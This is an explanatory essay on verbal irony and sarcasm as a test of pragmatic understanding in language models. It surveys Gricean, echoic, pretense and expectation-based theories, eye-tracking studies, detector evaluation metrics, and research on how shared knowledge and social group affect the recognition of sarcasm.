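# Sarcasm and irony as a test of pragmatic understanding in language models

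## What irony and sarcasm ask of a reader

In verbal irony, a speaker says something while signalling an attitude at odds with its literal meaning, and intends the hearer to notice. Sarcasm is verbal irony that mocks or criticises a target. Both are common in everyday talk, and a hearer who considers only the literal meaning will misunderstand them. For example, a host might understand every word of a guest's sarcastic compliment but miss the criticism and thank the guest. Researchers therefore use irony and sarcasm to test whether language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, have pragmatic understanding. This is the ability to work out what a speaker means from the words, the situation and the speaker's likely aims.

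The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words express, while the intended meaning is what a speaker wants to get across with it. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* gives the example of someone who complains about a completely burned roast chicken by saying "Congratulations, perfect cooking!", which literally praises the cook.

Theorists still argue over how irony works, but most accept that it expresses an attitude, usually a dismissive one, which the hearer has to infer. The traditional definition, saying the opposite of what one means, fits the chicken example but fails for many others. The linguists Giora and Attardo, in *Irony*, cite "he has made such a good job of discrediting himself", whose speaker does not mean that the man did it badly. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, imagine one friend asking another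 after a disappointing restaurant lunch, "Did you remember to get their business card?" Her question has no opposite, but it conveys scorn for her own earlier hope that the restaurant would be worth a second visit.

In Giora and Attardo's example of situational irony, a rescuer saves a drowning person and then finds that it is the rescuer's worst enemy. Nobody has said anything, so there is no speaker's meaning to recover. Research on language technology does not always distinguish this from verbal irony. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) uses a definition for data from a 2018 irony-detection competition that covers gaps between expectations and reality as well as gaps between words and meaning, so it would include the rescue.

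The line between irony and sarcasm is also unclear. Irony can be friendly, as in Giora and Attardo's example "A little known writer from Stratford-upon-Avon, by the name of Shakespeare", while sarcasm is aggressive. But some scholars doubt that anyone can draw a sharp boundary, and many younger American speakers now use "sarcasm" for all verbal irony. Many datasets also use the two words interchangeably, so a remark labeled "sarcastic" may not mock anyone.

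### Two remarks

Two people step out into a downpour, and one says, "Lovely weather." The remark clashes with what they can both see. Linguists call such a clash incongruity. It can occur within the wording of an utterance, between the utterance and its setting, or between the utterance and what people know about the world.

A woman says to a colleague about a dripping tap, "Ben says it's a five-minute job." Nothing in the sentence is odd, and nothing in the room contradicts it. A stranger would take it as an estimate, but a colleague who knows that Ben's jobs take all day would hear a joke at Ben's expense. This kind of ironic reading is knowledge-dependent, because the hearer needs a fact that the text does not contain. The remark may even be literally true, since Ben may have said exactly that.

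Three ideas from linguistics and psychology help to explain how hearers manage either remark.

The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the word implicature for what a speaker means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies that she has to work. She means that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. Grice held that people in conversation generally cooperate by trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When a speaker seems to break these rules, the hearer looks for a meaning that would fit them. With "Lovely weather", the hearer reasons roughly as follows. The speaker cannot believe her words and knows that her companion can see this, but she has given no sign of leaving the conversation. She must therefore mean something else, most obviously that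 the weather is awful. The account has a known weakness, because a hearer doesn't always have an obvious falsehood to start from. In the same encyclopedia entry, Don, a truck driver in a blizzard, tells his dispatcher Carla that the weather is lovely. Carla is in sunny Denver and may not know what Don can see, and a literal report would have suited the conversation. The Ben remark raises the same difficulty more sharply, because a hearer can check that Ben said it and still miss the joke.

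Common ground is what speaker and hearer both know and know that they both know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes it from information that people merely share. If Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately, both men know it. If she writes to them jointly, each also knows that the other knows. One definition requires three layers of belief: both people believe something, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that this second layer holds. Other theorists hold that the layers continue without end, which critics dismiss as psychologically absurd. A couple of layers matter a good deal for the remark about Ben. Suppose the colleague has privately noticed how slow Ben is but doesn't know whether the woman has noticed too. He may suspect a joke, but he can't be sure,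 and she can't count on him to get it.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. Psychologists test it with stories about false beliefs. In a first-order story, Sally does not know that somebody has moved her marble, and the child must say where she will look for it. A second-order story concerns a belief about a belief, such as John's mistaken belief that Mary thinks the ice-cream van is at the park. Irony seems to draw on the second-order kind, since the speaker typically wants the hearer to know that the words are false. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous cite a study of children aged five, seven and nine in which success on a second-order task predicted irony understanding even after controls for age, memory and vocabulary. The explanation for this correlation is disputed. The linguist Deirdre Wilson suggests that both tasks involve judging whether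 somebody's thought is true, as well as representing that thought. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* notes the worry that many theory-of-mind tests build in non-autistic social norms and so may treat autistic people unfairly.

### Lies, mistakes and metaphors

Whether a remark that clashes with the facts is ironic depends on the speaker's beliefs and aims. Suppose a man in a windowless office says "Lovely weather" while it pours outside. If he believes what he says, he is mistaken. If he knows about the rain but wants a friend to believe him so that she will drive over, he is lying. If he knows about the rain and wants a friend who has just walked in soaked to see that he knows, he is being ironic.

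Metaphor is harder to separate from irony, because a metaphorical speaker also knowingly says something false without wishing to deceive. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous give the example "The restaurant was a trap", which nobody takes as a claim about a device for catching animals. But a metaphorical speaker endorses the thought that the figure expresses, whereas an ironist distances herself from the thought that her words express. On one account, she implicitly attributes that thought to somebody else or to her earlier self. An evident falsehood can therefore alert a hearer to figurative speech without showing which figure it is.

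Children seem to learn these distinctions slowly. The studies that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review suggest that young children take irony for a mistake, older children take it for a lie, and they recognise it only later. In one study, nine-year-olds still tended to hear ironic remarks as lies, and children did not reliably separate irony from deception until thirteen. Adults can have the same trouble. Winner, Brownell and colleagues (1998), in *Distinguishing Lies from Jokes*, tested people with right-hemisphere brain damage and found that those who were better at inferring second-order beliefs were also better at telling lies from ironic jokes.

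Mazzarella and Pouscoulous conclude that detecting a clash with the context is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding irony. Lies and errors also clash with the context, and a hearer who doesn't know the facts, or disagrees about them, can still recognize the speaker's attitude from a tone of voice or a raised eyebrow. This matters for testing language models because an experimenter can turn irony into a lie by changing only what the speaker wants the hearer to believe, while keeping the words and facts the same.

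### Violated expectation and needed knowledge

The weather remark can be explained by violated expectation. People hope for a dry day, the day is wet, and the remark draws attention to the gap. The Ben remark highlights the knowledge a hearer needs. This contrast is useful and has parallels in how engineers have built sarcasm detectors, but it draws on several theories and is not an agreed taxonomy. Giora and Attardo list treatments of irony as a figure of speech, an implicature, a speech act, an echo, a pretense and a reminder, among others, and add that the list is incomplete.

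The examples also don't divide neatly. Ben's estimate also sets up an expectation that his record contradicts. "Lovely weather" draws on knowledge too, if only the knowledge that most people dislike getting wet. When Don says it to Carla over the telephone, it depends on facts she may not know. Whether an ironic remark needs outside knowledge therefore depends partly on who is listening and what they can see, and a dataset that leaves out a remark's setting can make an easy case impossible.

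### How a machine gives an answer, and how researchers score it

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* how a large model learns about language and the world by making such predictions over a vast body of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. A user steers it with a prompt, a piece of text that the model continues. To get a sarcasm judgement, the user can paste in a comment, ask whether it is sarcastic, and see whether "yes" or "no" is the more probable continuation. Prompting does not change the model's stored parameters, even when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

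A trained classifier learns from texts that researchers have labelled "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic", adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. In the simplest version, each feature of a text, such as a particular word or an exclamation mark, gets a weight, and the program adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of texts, so if the sarcastic ones happen to contain more exclamation marks, it learns to treat exclamation marks as a sign of sarcasm. A general model given a prompt has not been fitted to that collection, although its training text contained a great deal of sarcasm and discussion of sarcasm.

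Suppose a detector is given 100 comments, 20 of them sarcastic, and flags 25, of which 15 are sarcastic. Accuracy is the share of all comments that it sorts correctly. Here it sorts 15 sarcastic and 70 ordinary comments correctly, so its accuracy is 85%, only five points higher than that of a program that never flags anything. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are sarcastic, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of sarcastic comments that the detector finds, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is closer to the lower of the two.

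| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 85% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Flags nothing | 80% | none flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 20% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The coin's row gives one version of chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Chance level depends on the share of comments that are sarcastic. If half of the comments were sarcastic, the program that flags everything would get an F-score of 0.67.

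*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, given the plainest prompt, correctly identified 99% of the ironic texts but only 6% of the non-ironic ones. Its F-score for irony looks respectable at 0.69, but its accuracy was 0.54 and its F-score for non-ironic texts was 0.12. Averaging the two F-scores gives a "macro" F-score of 0.41. In the same experiments, a GPT model's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.67 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It caught slightly more irony but also mislabeled many more non-ironic texts as ironic.

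### Intent or cue

Even on a fair mix of examples, a high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Suppose a model correctly labels "Lovely weather", said in the rain, as sarcastic. It may have combined the rain, the words and the speaker's likely aims. Or it may have reacted to a surface cue, such as a word, punctuation mark or tone of voice that tends to accompany sarcasm, since "lovely weather" is close to a stock phrase for complaining about rain. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for pragmatic reasoning, describes a gap of this kind between surface detection and genuine pragmatic understanding.

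Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, review experiments in which people judged irony without working out anybody's state of mind. In one, participants read that Anaïs, always a strong student, blanked in her final exam, then left her friend David a message saying it had gone smoothly. David didn't know she had blanked, so he had no reason to hear irony. Participants were asked to judge the message from David's point of view, but under time pressure they tended to call it ironic, because it was ironic given what they themselves knew. In another experiment, participants had to decide which of two books a speaker wanted. Background about the speaker's tastes made them slower but more accurate, while an ironic tone made them faster but no more accurate.

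People also rely on cues, and the same person may judge by tone on one occasion and reason about beliefs on another. A correct label is therefore weak evidence of inference, in people as well as in models. Katsos and Kissine note that autistic participants may classify sarcastic utterances accurately when the intonation is marked, but perform at chance when intonation doesn't help and they must take the speaker's perspective. A test that used only marked intonation would have missed this difference.

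## Irony as a violated expectation

Many theorists explain irony by a clash like the one between the remark "Lovely weather" and a downpour. On their accounts, the hearer notices that something about the remark is out of place and then looks for what the speaker means. They disagree about what is out of place: the truth of the words, somebody's earlier hope, a social norm, or the fit between the remark and the occasion. They also disagree about whether a hearer must process the literal meaning first, which psychologists can test by timing people as they read.

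### Breaking the rule of truthfulness

Grice called his rules of conversation maxims, and one of them forbids saying what you believe to be false. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975) he distinguishes several ways of breaking a maxim. A speaker may break it quietly and so mislead people, as a liar does, or flout it, breaking it so blatantly that nobody could think he wants to mislead. Irony is one of Grice's examples of flouting.

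Grice's example is a man, A, whose close friend X has betrayed one of his secrets to a business rival. A tells people who know about the betrayal, "X is a fine friend." They reason as the companion in the rain does about "Lovely weather", and conclude that A must mean something else. Grice adds that this should be a proposition obviously related to A's words. The most obvious candidate is the contradictory, that X is not a fine friend. The metaphor "You are the cream in my coffee" cannot be literally true of a person, so its contradictory is a truism that nobody would bother to convey, and the hearer looks for a resemblance instead.

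For Grice, the hearer replaces the literal meaning with another. Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the use-mention distinction*, ask why people make ironic remarks at all, which Grice does not explain. A could simply have called X a rotten friend. His hearers already know about the betrayal, so they learn little from the reversed message.

Politeness is one possible motive for irony, since the kind words might soften the criticism. Giora's 1998 survey describes work in which people judged the literal "How terribly slow you are", said to the loser of a race, to be more aggressive than the ironic "How terribly fast you are". But the psychologist Herbert Colston later found that irony made condemnation harsher. He suggested that tone of voice had produced the earlier result, because participants in that work had listened to recordings.

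The philosopher Mitchell Green adds a different objection in *Irony as Expression (of a Sense of the Absurd)* (2017). He points out that the proposition "X is not a fine friend" does not by itself account for the scorn in A's remark. There is also not always a whole statement to reverse. Green imagines a mugging victim reporting that the assailant took the wallet but "generously" left 11 cents. The report is sincere, and only the word "generously" is ironic.

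### Echoes and reminders

Sperber and Wilson's alternative starts from the difference between stating a thought and mentioning somebody's thought. A man says, "It's a lovely day for a picnic", and he and a woman set out. If the sun shines, she may repeat his words happily to endorse them. If it rains, she may repeat them with scorn. Sperber and Wilson hold that the hearer interprets both replies in the same way, by recognising the echo and then the speaker's attitude to what is echoed. The replies differ only in attitude, and people call the scornful one irony. The hearer concludes from it that the forecast was foolish. The hearer may also infer the opposite of the literal meaning, but the speaker did not make the remark to convey it.

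In the downpour, though, nobody needs to have said that the weather would be lovely, so Sperber and Wilson count more than repeated words as echoes. *Irony and relevance* (1998) gives the example of someone who promises to be ready by five. A friend can echo the promise with "Sure, you'll be ready at five", or echo a norm or standard expectation with "You're so punctual!" or "It's a great virtue to be on time!" Sperber and Wilson deny that this makes every utterance an echo, because for most utterances a hearer can find no thought or norm that the speaker might be echoing.

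Kreuz and Glucksberg (1989), in *How to Be Sarcastic*, made the failed expectation more central. In their echoic reminder theory, listeners recognise sarcasm when they notice that the speaker is alluding to an earlier state of affairs, which reminds them of what people expected or hoped for. The speaker doesn't have to quote anybody and can simply allude to a shared hope, such as for a dry day.

Both accounts imply that irony needs something to refer back to, whereas Grice's requires only an evident falsehood. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, examined this difference by giving readers anecdotes with and without an earlier thought for the speaker to echo, and the results favoured mention theory. Giora's survey reports some further support from a finding that people read ironic remarks faster when the echo was explicit. These findings show that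 an echo helps, but not that irony always contains one.

Critics of the echoic account have looked for ironic remarks that echo nothing. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, who explain irony as a kind of pretense, cited Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 satire that recommends eating the children of the Irish poor, because no one can trace whose opinion Swift is echoing. The computer scientist Akira Utsumi gives another example in *A Unified Theory of Irony and Its Computational Formalization* (1996). Two friends plan a trip to the beach, but the day turns out cold and stormy, and one of them looks out of the window and says, "Maybe the beach is crowded with people." She had never thought about crowds, which are only something that good weather would have brought. The linguist Carmen Curcó's extension of the echoic account seems to cover this, since it allows an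 ironist to dissociate herself from something that her words assume or imply, but each such extension makes the account harder to refute.

### Why "Terrible weather" is harder

If someone steps out into brilliant sunshine and says "Terrible weather", a companion is more likely to be puzzled than amused, although the words contradict the facts as sharply as "Lovely weather" does in the rain. If irony were only a matter of saying something obviously false, the two remarks should work equally well as irony.

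Kreuz and Glucksberg attribute the difference to most norms being positive. People generally hope for good weather, loyal friends and competent work, and society expects them to. A positive remark can allude to such a norm, so "A fine friend you are" works on almost any friend who has behaved badly. People don't generally expect disloyalty, so "You're a terrible friend", said to a loyal one, needs an explicit antecedent, such as the friend's own worry that he has let the speaker down. Similarly, "Terrible weather" is easy to understand on a fine day if the companion insisted all morning that it would pour. Kreuz and Glucksberg ran three experiments using scenarios with and without an explicit victim of the sarcasm, who could supply the antecedent, and the results supported their theory.

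One of Green's examples fits this pattern. Morgan often calls herself selfish, and then her friends find her making a large anonymous donation. One of them says, "Always looking out for Number One, I see." The friend uses negative words although she admires Morgan, and the irony succeeds because the belief she is mocking came from Morgan. Green thinks such admiring irony is a problem for Sperber and Wilson, who define irony by a dissociative attitude. They could reply that the friend dissociates herself from Morgan's self-description while admiring what Morgan did.

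A harder case comes from Giora's survey. Two people walk through a rich neighbourhood full of Ferraris and Jaguars, and one says, "What a junkyard!" Nobody predicted a junkyard, and no norm calls for one. Giora answers that the speaker might prefer a junkyard to the display of wealth, so the negative words still describe what the speaker would rather see. If so, the ironic contrast usually comes from a positive norm but can also come from the speaker's own tastes.

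### Displays, misfits and indirect negation

Utsumi thought that earlier theorists had confused what makes a remark ironic with how a hearer recognises it, so he treated the two separately. A remark can be ironic only in what he calls an ironic environment, where the speaker had an expectation, it failed, and the speaker feels negatively about the failure. The remark must also display this environment implicitly, by alluding to the expectation, being insincere in some way, and hinting at the feeling.

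His example is a mother who asks her son to tidy his room and finds that he has done a sloppy job. She is being ironic if she understates the problem by saying "This room may be slightly messy", or if she asks with excessive politeness whether he would mind if she asked him to clean it. "I'm disappointed with the messy room" is not ironic, even though the same hope has failed, because she states her feeling directly and sincerely.

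A hearer needs to recognise only two of the three elements of the display, so long as nothing in the situation rules out the third. In Utsumi's example, Candy bakes a pizza because she is hungry. Her husband eats all of it, and she says, "I'm not hungry at all." If he had no idea that she was hungry, he cannot see that the remark is false, so he cannot reason as Grice describes. He may still hear the irony, perhaps from her tone, and then learn that he has eaten her dinner. More often the hearer already knows about the failed expectation and learns, or confirms, how the speaker feels about it. The rule also means that people will sometimes hear irony where the speaker intended none, which psychologists have observed.

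In a later version, Utsumi (2000), in *Verbal irony as implicit display of ironic environment*, treats irony as a matter of degree, depending on how closely a remark resembles a prototype. The formula is:

d(U) = d_m × d_a + (1 − d_m) × d_d + d_i + d_e

Here d(U) is how ironic the utterance is, and d_m is how manifest the speaker's expectation is in the context. The remaining terms measure how strongly the utterance alludes to that expectation (d_a), the utterance's polarity (d_d), which is highest for positive wording, its insincerity (d_i), and how far it conveys the negative attitude indirectly (d_e). As the expectation becomes more manifest, the first two products give more weight to allusion and less to positive wording.

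If, for illustration, each term runs from 0 to 1 and insincerity and attitude are both 1, then "Lovely weather" said in the rain scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, even when nobody has mentioned hoping for good weather. "Terrible weather" said in sunshine scores 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 when nobody has predicted bad weather. If a companion has been predicting storms all morning, the allusion term rises to 1 and "Terrible weather" also scores 3. The formula thus reproduces Kreuz and Glucksberg's asymmetry.

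Attardo (2000) puts less weight on expectations. *Irony as Relevant Inappropriateness* argues that an ironic remark is both inappropriate to its context and relevant to it. The hearer first finds that the remark does not fit, then looks for a point that would make it relevant. The remark need not be false. A farmer who says "What a lovely day for a picnic" under a hot sun during a drought may be speaking the literal truth, but the remark is ironic because picnics are out of place in a drought. An ironic remark must also be relevant, because one that is merely out of place is a non sequitur.

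Giora's own theory treats irony as negation without a "not". The speaker names a desirable state of affairs to convey how far the real one falls short. On Grice's account, the hearer discards the literal meaning once it has proved impossible, whereas on Giora's the hearer keeps it and compares it with reality. Two kinds of evidence support her. In experiments by Giora and colleagues, test words related to the literal meaning of an ironic sentence were still easy to recognise two seconds after the sentence ended, when the ironic meaning was also available. Giora and Attardo also describe an hour-long conversation among five friends in which 75% of the responses to sarcastic remarks took up the literal meaning, as someone might answer "Lovely weather" with "Yes, shall we sunbathe?"

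### What reading times reveal

Theorists disagree about the order in which readers process the two meanings, so they predict different reading times. If readers must reject a literal meaning before they reach the ironic one, sarcasm should always take longer to read than the same words meant literally. If a helpful context lets them reach the intended meaning directly, sarcasm should take no longer. According to Giora's graded salience hypothesis, which lies between these two views, readers first retrieve the most familiar meanings. They should therefore be quick to understand "big deal", which people often use sarcastically, and slow to understand a sarcastic remark they have never seen before.

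Țurcan and Filik (2016), in *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension*, tested these predictions by tracking people's eyes as they read short stories. In one, Dean and Chloe are on holiday in Valencia. In half of the versions, Dean makes his expectation explicit by asking Chloe to think of something thrilling for their last day. In the others, the pair are just unsure what to do. Chloe then suggests either a Formula 1 race, Dean's favourite sport, or staying in the hotel to watch television, which is described as "quite boring". Dean answers, "Your suggestion is stirring!" The key word is "stirring", because it settles whether he is sincere. Țurcan and Filik take Utsumi's theory to predict that people will read sarcastic remarks as quickly as sincere ones when the expectation is explicit, and more slowly when it isn't.

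Their first experiment had 32 students read 24 such stories, all ending with unfamiliar remarks. Readers took 527 milliseconds to get past the last word of a sarcastic remark and 441 for a literal one, counting from when they first reached the word and including any looks back. The explicit expectation did not change this gap. It sped up reading only after sincere compliments, where readers got through the next words in 396 milliseconds on first pass if Dean had stated his wish and 471 if he had not.

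The second experiment, with 64 students and 48 stories, added familiar remarks such as "So excited!" The table gives average reading times in milliseconds for the deciding word.

| Remark | Until moving on, literal | Until moving on, sarcastic | Total, literal | Total, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 402 | 477 | 321 | 377 |
| Familiar | 311 | 333 | 264 | 293 |

Total reading time includes rereading of the word but not looks back at earlier text. Until readers moved on from the word, familiar sarcasm was not reliably slower to read than familiar sincerity, which is what Giora's hypothesis predicts. In total reading time it was slower, so the advantage of familiarity did not last. Țurcan and Filik suggest that readers keep both meanings in mind and need time to deal with the conflict between them, which fits Giora's idea of negation. Once again, stating the expectation did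 not make sarcasm faster to read.

This result counts against Utsumi less than it first appears to. Țurcan and Filik used only positive remarks that meant the opposite of what they stated, so allusion and polarity were both at their maximum. If those two maximums are equal, d_m cancels out of the formula, and a remark scores the same whether or not the context states the expectation. Kreuz and Glucksberg would not expect much of a difference either, because a positive remark needs no explicit antecedent when readers already know, for example, that people want to enjoy the last day of a holiday. Comparing negative remarks with and without a stated expectation would have been a harder test. Țurcan and Filik allow that an even more explicit expectation might have had an effect, though their readers did expect sarcasm more often after the explicit versions.

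Giora and Attardo report a similar result from a study in which a frustrated expectation by itself neither led readers to expect an ironic remark nor helped them understand one faster than a fulfilled expectation did. Readers were fastest when the story set up no expectation. A frustrated expectation therefore does not seem to help readers understand irony quickly. They could still use it eventually to make sense of the remark, because reading times measure the effort of reaching an interpretation and not the reasons for settling on it.

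### Clashes without irony, and irony without falsehood

Any theory that starts from a clash has to rule out lies and honest mistakes, which also clash with the facts. Grice can exclude both, because a liar breaks the maxim of truthfulness secretly and someone who is mistaken doesn't believe he is breaking it. Utsumi excludes them because they either don't allude to a failed expectation or don't hint at the speaker's feelings about it. Allusion alone would not exclude every lie. A boy who has broken his mother's vase and tells her it is fine is lying, yet he refers to exactly the state of affairs she expects. On both accounts, then, the hearer also has to judge the speaker's aims.

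Adding an attitude to the clash may not be enough either. Green describes Sydney, who stands in front of a burning firehouse and says, "Oh, that's just terrible." A burning firehouse violates a norm, and she plainly disapproves, but she isn't being ironic. Green concludes that the echoic account is too broad. Its defenders can fairly reply that Sydney disapproves of the fire but doesn't scorn the idea that firehouses ought to stay standing. An ironist who said "Good to know we're in safe hands" would scorn the idea that the fire service has things under control. Utsumi's theory excludes Sydney's remark more simply, because she states her feeling sincerely and directly.

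It is also doubtful that irony requires a falsehood. When Utsumi's mother looks around the messy room, she might also say, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She does love such children, so the sentence is true. In a similar example from Green, a neighbour is so fussy about his lawn that the speaker telephones to report a single fallen leaf, and the report is true.

Dynel (2017), in *The Irony of Irony*, defends a revised version of Grice against such examples. She moves the falsehood from what the speaker says to what the speaker pretends to imply. The mother's remark seems beside the point in a messy room, so it flouts the maxim of relevance. It would be relevant if she were praising her son for his tidiness, and the hearer briefly considers that implication. But that implication is obviously untrue, so the hearer reverses it and arrives at her criticism. Dynel offers this as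 a logical reconstruction and does not claim that people go through these steps in their heads. She also argues that many of the supposed examples in the literature are not ironies of this kind, and that some are not ironies at all. She may well be right, but excluding those examples makes the theory's success with the rest weaker evidence for it.

The other theorists can account for a true ironic remark with little difficulty. Attardo requires only that it be inappropriate, and Utsumi that it be insincere in some respect, which includes being irrelevant or too polite. Sperber and Wilson never required a falsehood. But if an ironic remark can be true, a hearer can no longer find the clash by checking the words against the scene. For example, the remark about Ben's five-minute job violates an expectation only for a hearer who already knows Ben.

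## Irony that depends on shared knowledge

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig built their theory of irony around a divided audience, such as the colleague and the stranger who hear "Ben says it's a five-minute job" about a dripping tap. In *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), they argue that an ironic speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgment talking to an uninitiated audience, who would take the words at face value. She intends her real addressee to see through the pretense and discover her attitude towards the person she is playing, towards anyone who would believe that person, and towards the words themselves.

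The speaker who says "Lovely weather" pretends to be someone silly enough to admire a downpour, and her companion recognizes the pretense because they are both getting wet. In the tap example, the woman pretends to be someone who trusts Ben's estimates and is passing one on in good faith. Her colleague recognizes the pretense because they have both watched Ben's jobs drag on. The stranger, who hasn't, is the kind of listener she is pretending to address.

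The theory also suggests a different explanation for the result that Jorgensen and colleagues used to support the echoic account. If both characters in a story heard the thought that the speaker echoes, that thought is also part of their common ground, and a reader who knows this can more easily tell that the speaker is pretending.

### Sperber's reply and a combined theory

Dan Sperber answered Clark and Gerrig in the same year. *Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt, 2014) recounts his example. Bill, who tends to say "I am a very patient person", loses his temper, and Judy remarks, "Bill is such a patient person." Sperber argued that she cannot be pretending to be Bill, because Bill would not use those words about himself, but that she can be echoing his opinion of himself.

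The philosopher Gregory Currie later replied that an ironist need not imitate anybody's actual words. Judy only has to speak as someone who thinks Bill is patient, which reminds her hearer of the person who really thinks so. This answers Sperber's objection, but it also brings the two theories much closer, because the hearer must now get from a pretended view to a real one. Popa-Wyatt considers this step essential because it would be pointless to mock a character who doesn't exist. In Popa-Wyatt's own theory, the speaker pretends to hold one thought, perhaps an exaggerated one, in order to echo another that somebody holds or might hold.

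The imaginary audience is harder to defend. Someone who burns the toast while alone in the kitchen and mutters "Brilliant" is mocking his own hopes, and adding an imaginary listener explains little. Popa-Wyatt allows that such a listener could represent the kind of people who would agree with the pretended view.

Recognizing the echo is not enough to understand the tap remark. A stranger can identify the echo at once, since the words "Ben says" name the man whose opinion the woman is repeating. The stranger can still miss the joke because he has no reason to think that she doubts Ben.

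In 1995 the psychologists Kumon-Nakamura, Glucksberg and Brown combined the two ideas in their allusional pretense theory. Creusere (2000) describes the theory's two main features in *A developmental test of theoretical perspectives on the understanding of verbal irony*. An ironic remark alludes to something, such as an earlier thought, a social convention or the way people expect others to behave, and it is pragmatically insincere. A remark can be insincere without being false, as when a speaker asks a question without wanting the answer. In an experiment with four types of speech act, people perceived both features far more often in remarks meant ironically than in remarks meant literally. In another, over-polite requests seemed more likely to convey irony than under-polite ones, presumably because over-politeness lets a speaker stay courteous while showing annoyance.

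This theory fits the tap remark well. The woman alludes to Ben's estimate. He did give that estimate, but she is insincere in offering it as useful information. A hearer can detect the insincerity only by knowing something about Ben, and the theory does not explain how the hearer gets that knowledge.

### Three stores of knowledge

It could come from the scene in view, from the history between two people, or from facts about a culture or the news.

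Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, give an example of irony that relies mainly on the scene. Alice finds an overbaked cake that Bob has forgotten in the oven and says, "Brilliant job!" Bob can see the cake, but to recognize the irony even in this simple case, he must also share her view that nobody should serve an overbaked cake.

Irony can depend on the history between two people. In an example Popa-Wyatt borrows from Deirdre Wilson, a passenger asks, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" The driver is extremely cautious and always keeps his tank full. He knows that she knows this, so he understands that she is making fun of him. A hitchhiker in the back seat would hear a sensible question. The passenger is mocking the anxious outlook that would make the question seem worth asking, not an earlier question that someone actually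 asked.

Another of Wilson's examples depends on knowing about a public figure: "Tim Henman is not the most charismatic tennis player in the world." The sentence is true, but its target is the devotion of the English player's blinkered fans, so someone who doesn't know of Henman or his fans will hear only mild criticism. Irony can also depend on knowing the news. One American told Oprea and Magdy that he was being sarcastic when he tweeted that some people were "not rich enough to get their precious cars in a garage". He explained that these people had put spikes on trees to keep birds from soiling their cars, but the tweet doesn't mention the trees or the birds.

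The tap remark can draw on any of the three stores of shared knowledge. Suppose a plumber who knows nothing about the office arrives to give a quote. If he can see only a dripping tap, he has no reason to doubt the estimate. If he can also see Ben lying under the sink at four in the afternoon, surrounded by pipes, he will get the joke even though he has never met Ben. A colleague who remembers Ben's last repair will get it without seeing this, provided he knows that the woman remembers the repair too.

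A hearer with neither advantage might still know that people often say "five-minute job" about tasks that take all day. This gives him reason to suspect irony, but he may mistake its target and think the woman is laughing at optimistic repairmen in general. He may also be wrong to suspect irony at all. If Ben is quick and reliable, she was simply reporting what he said.

Kreuz and his colleagues have tested whether the history between two people affects how readers take an ironic remark. Kreuz, Kassler and colleagues (1999), in *Tag questions and common ground effects in the perception of verbal irony*, found that it affected how appropriate the remark seemed but not how ironic. Kreuz and Link, in *Asymmetries in the Use of Verbal Irony*, found that readers rated remarks as more ironic, and read them faster, when the speaker and the target shared a lot of common ground. The irony ratings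 conflict, but in both studies readers treated irony as something that suits people who know each other.

Caucci and Kreuz (2012), in *Social and paralinguistic cues to sarcasm*, filmed pairs of friends and pairs of strangers in tasks designed to elicit sarcasm. The friends moved their heads, eyes and mouths more to signal it, even though they could presumably rely on what they both knew. Shared knowledge and visible signals therefore seem to occur together in conversation, so it is difficult to tell from ordinary examples which of the two a hearer is using.

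### Misfires between groups

Strangers on social media share no personal history and cannot see each other's faces, so they depend more on general knowledge. Oprea and Magdy measured how far recognising sarcasm depends on belonging to the same social group as the writer. They asked 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34, to submit one sarcastic tweet and three ordinary ones that they had already posted. Other people then judged the 240 tweets. For each group of writers, some judges matched the writers in age, gender, country and native language, some differed in one of these respects, and some differed in all of age, gender and country. Three judges from each group labelled each tweet.

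The table gives the results for the British women's tweets. For the last column, judges followed a link to the tweet and could also look at the author's profile and surrounding posts.

| Judges | Precision | Recall | F-score | F-score with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British women, 25–34 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| American men, over 45 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| British women, over 45 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
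| British men, 25–34 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| American women, 25–34 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Fluent non-native women, 25–34 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The older American men recognized almost as much of the sarcasm as the tweet writers' peers did. Each group had 90 chances to spot sarcasm in the 30 sarcastic tweets, and the scores imply that the peers spotted it 57 times and the older men 56. But the older men also judged sincere tweets to be sarcastic 67 times, against 31 for the peers. The outsiders here mistook sincerity for sarcasm more often than the reverse, though the usual picture of a misfire is an outsider who takes a joke literally.

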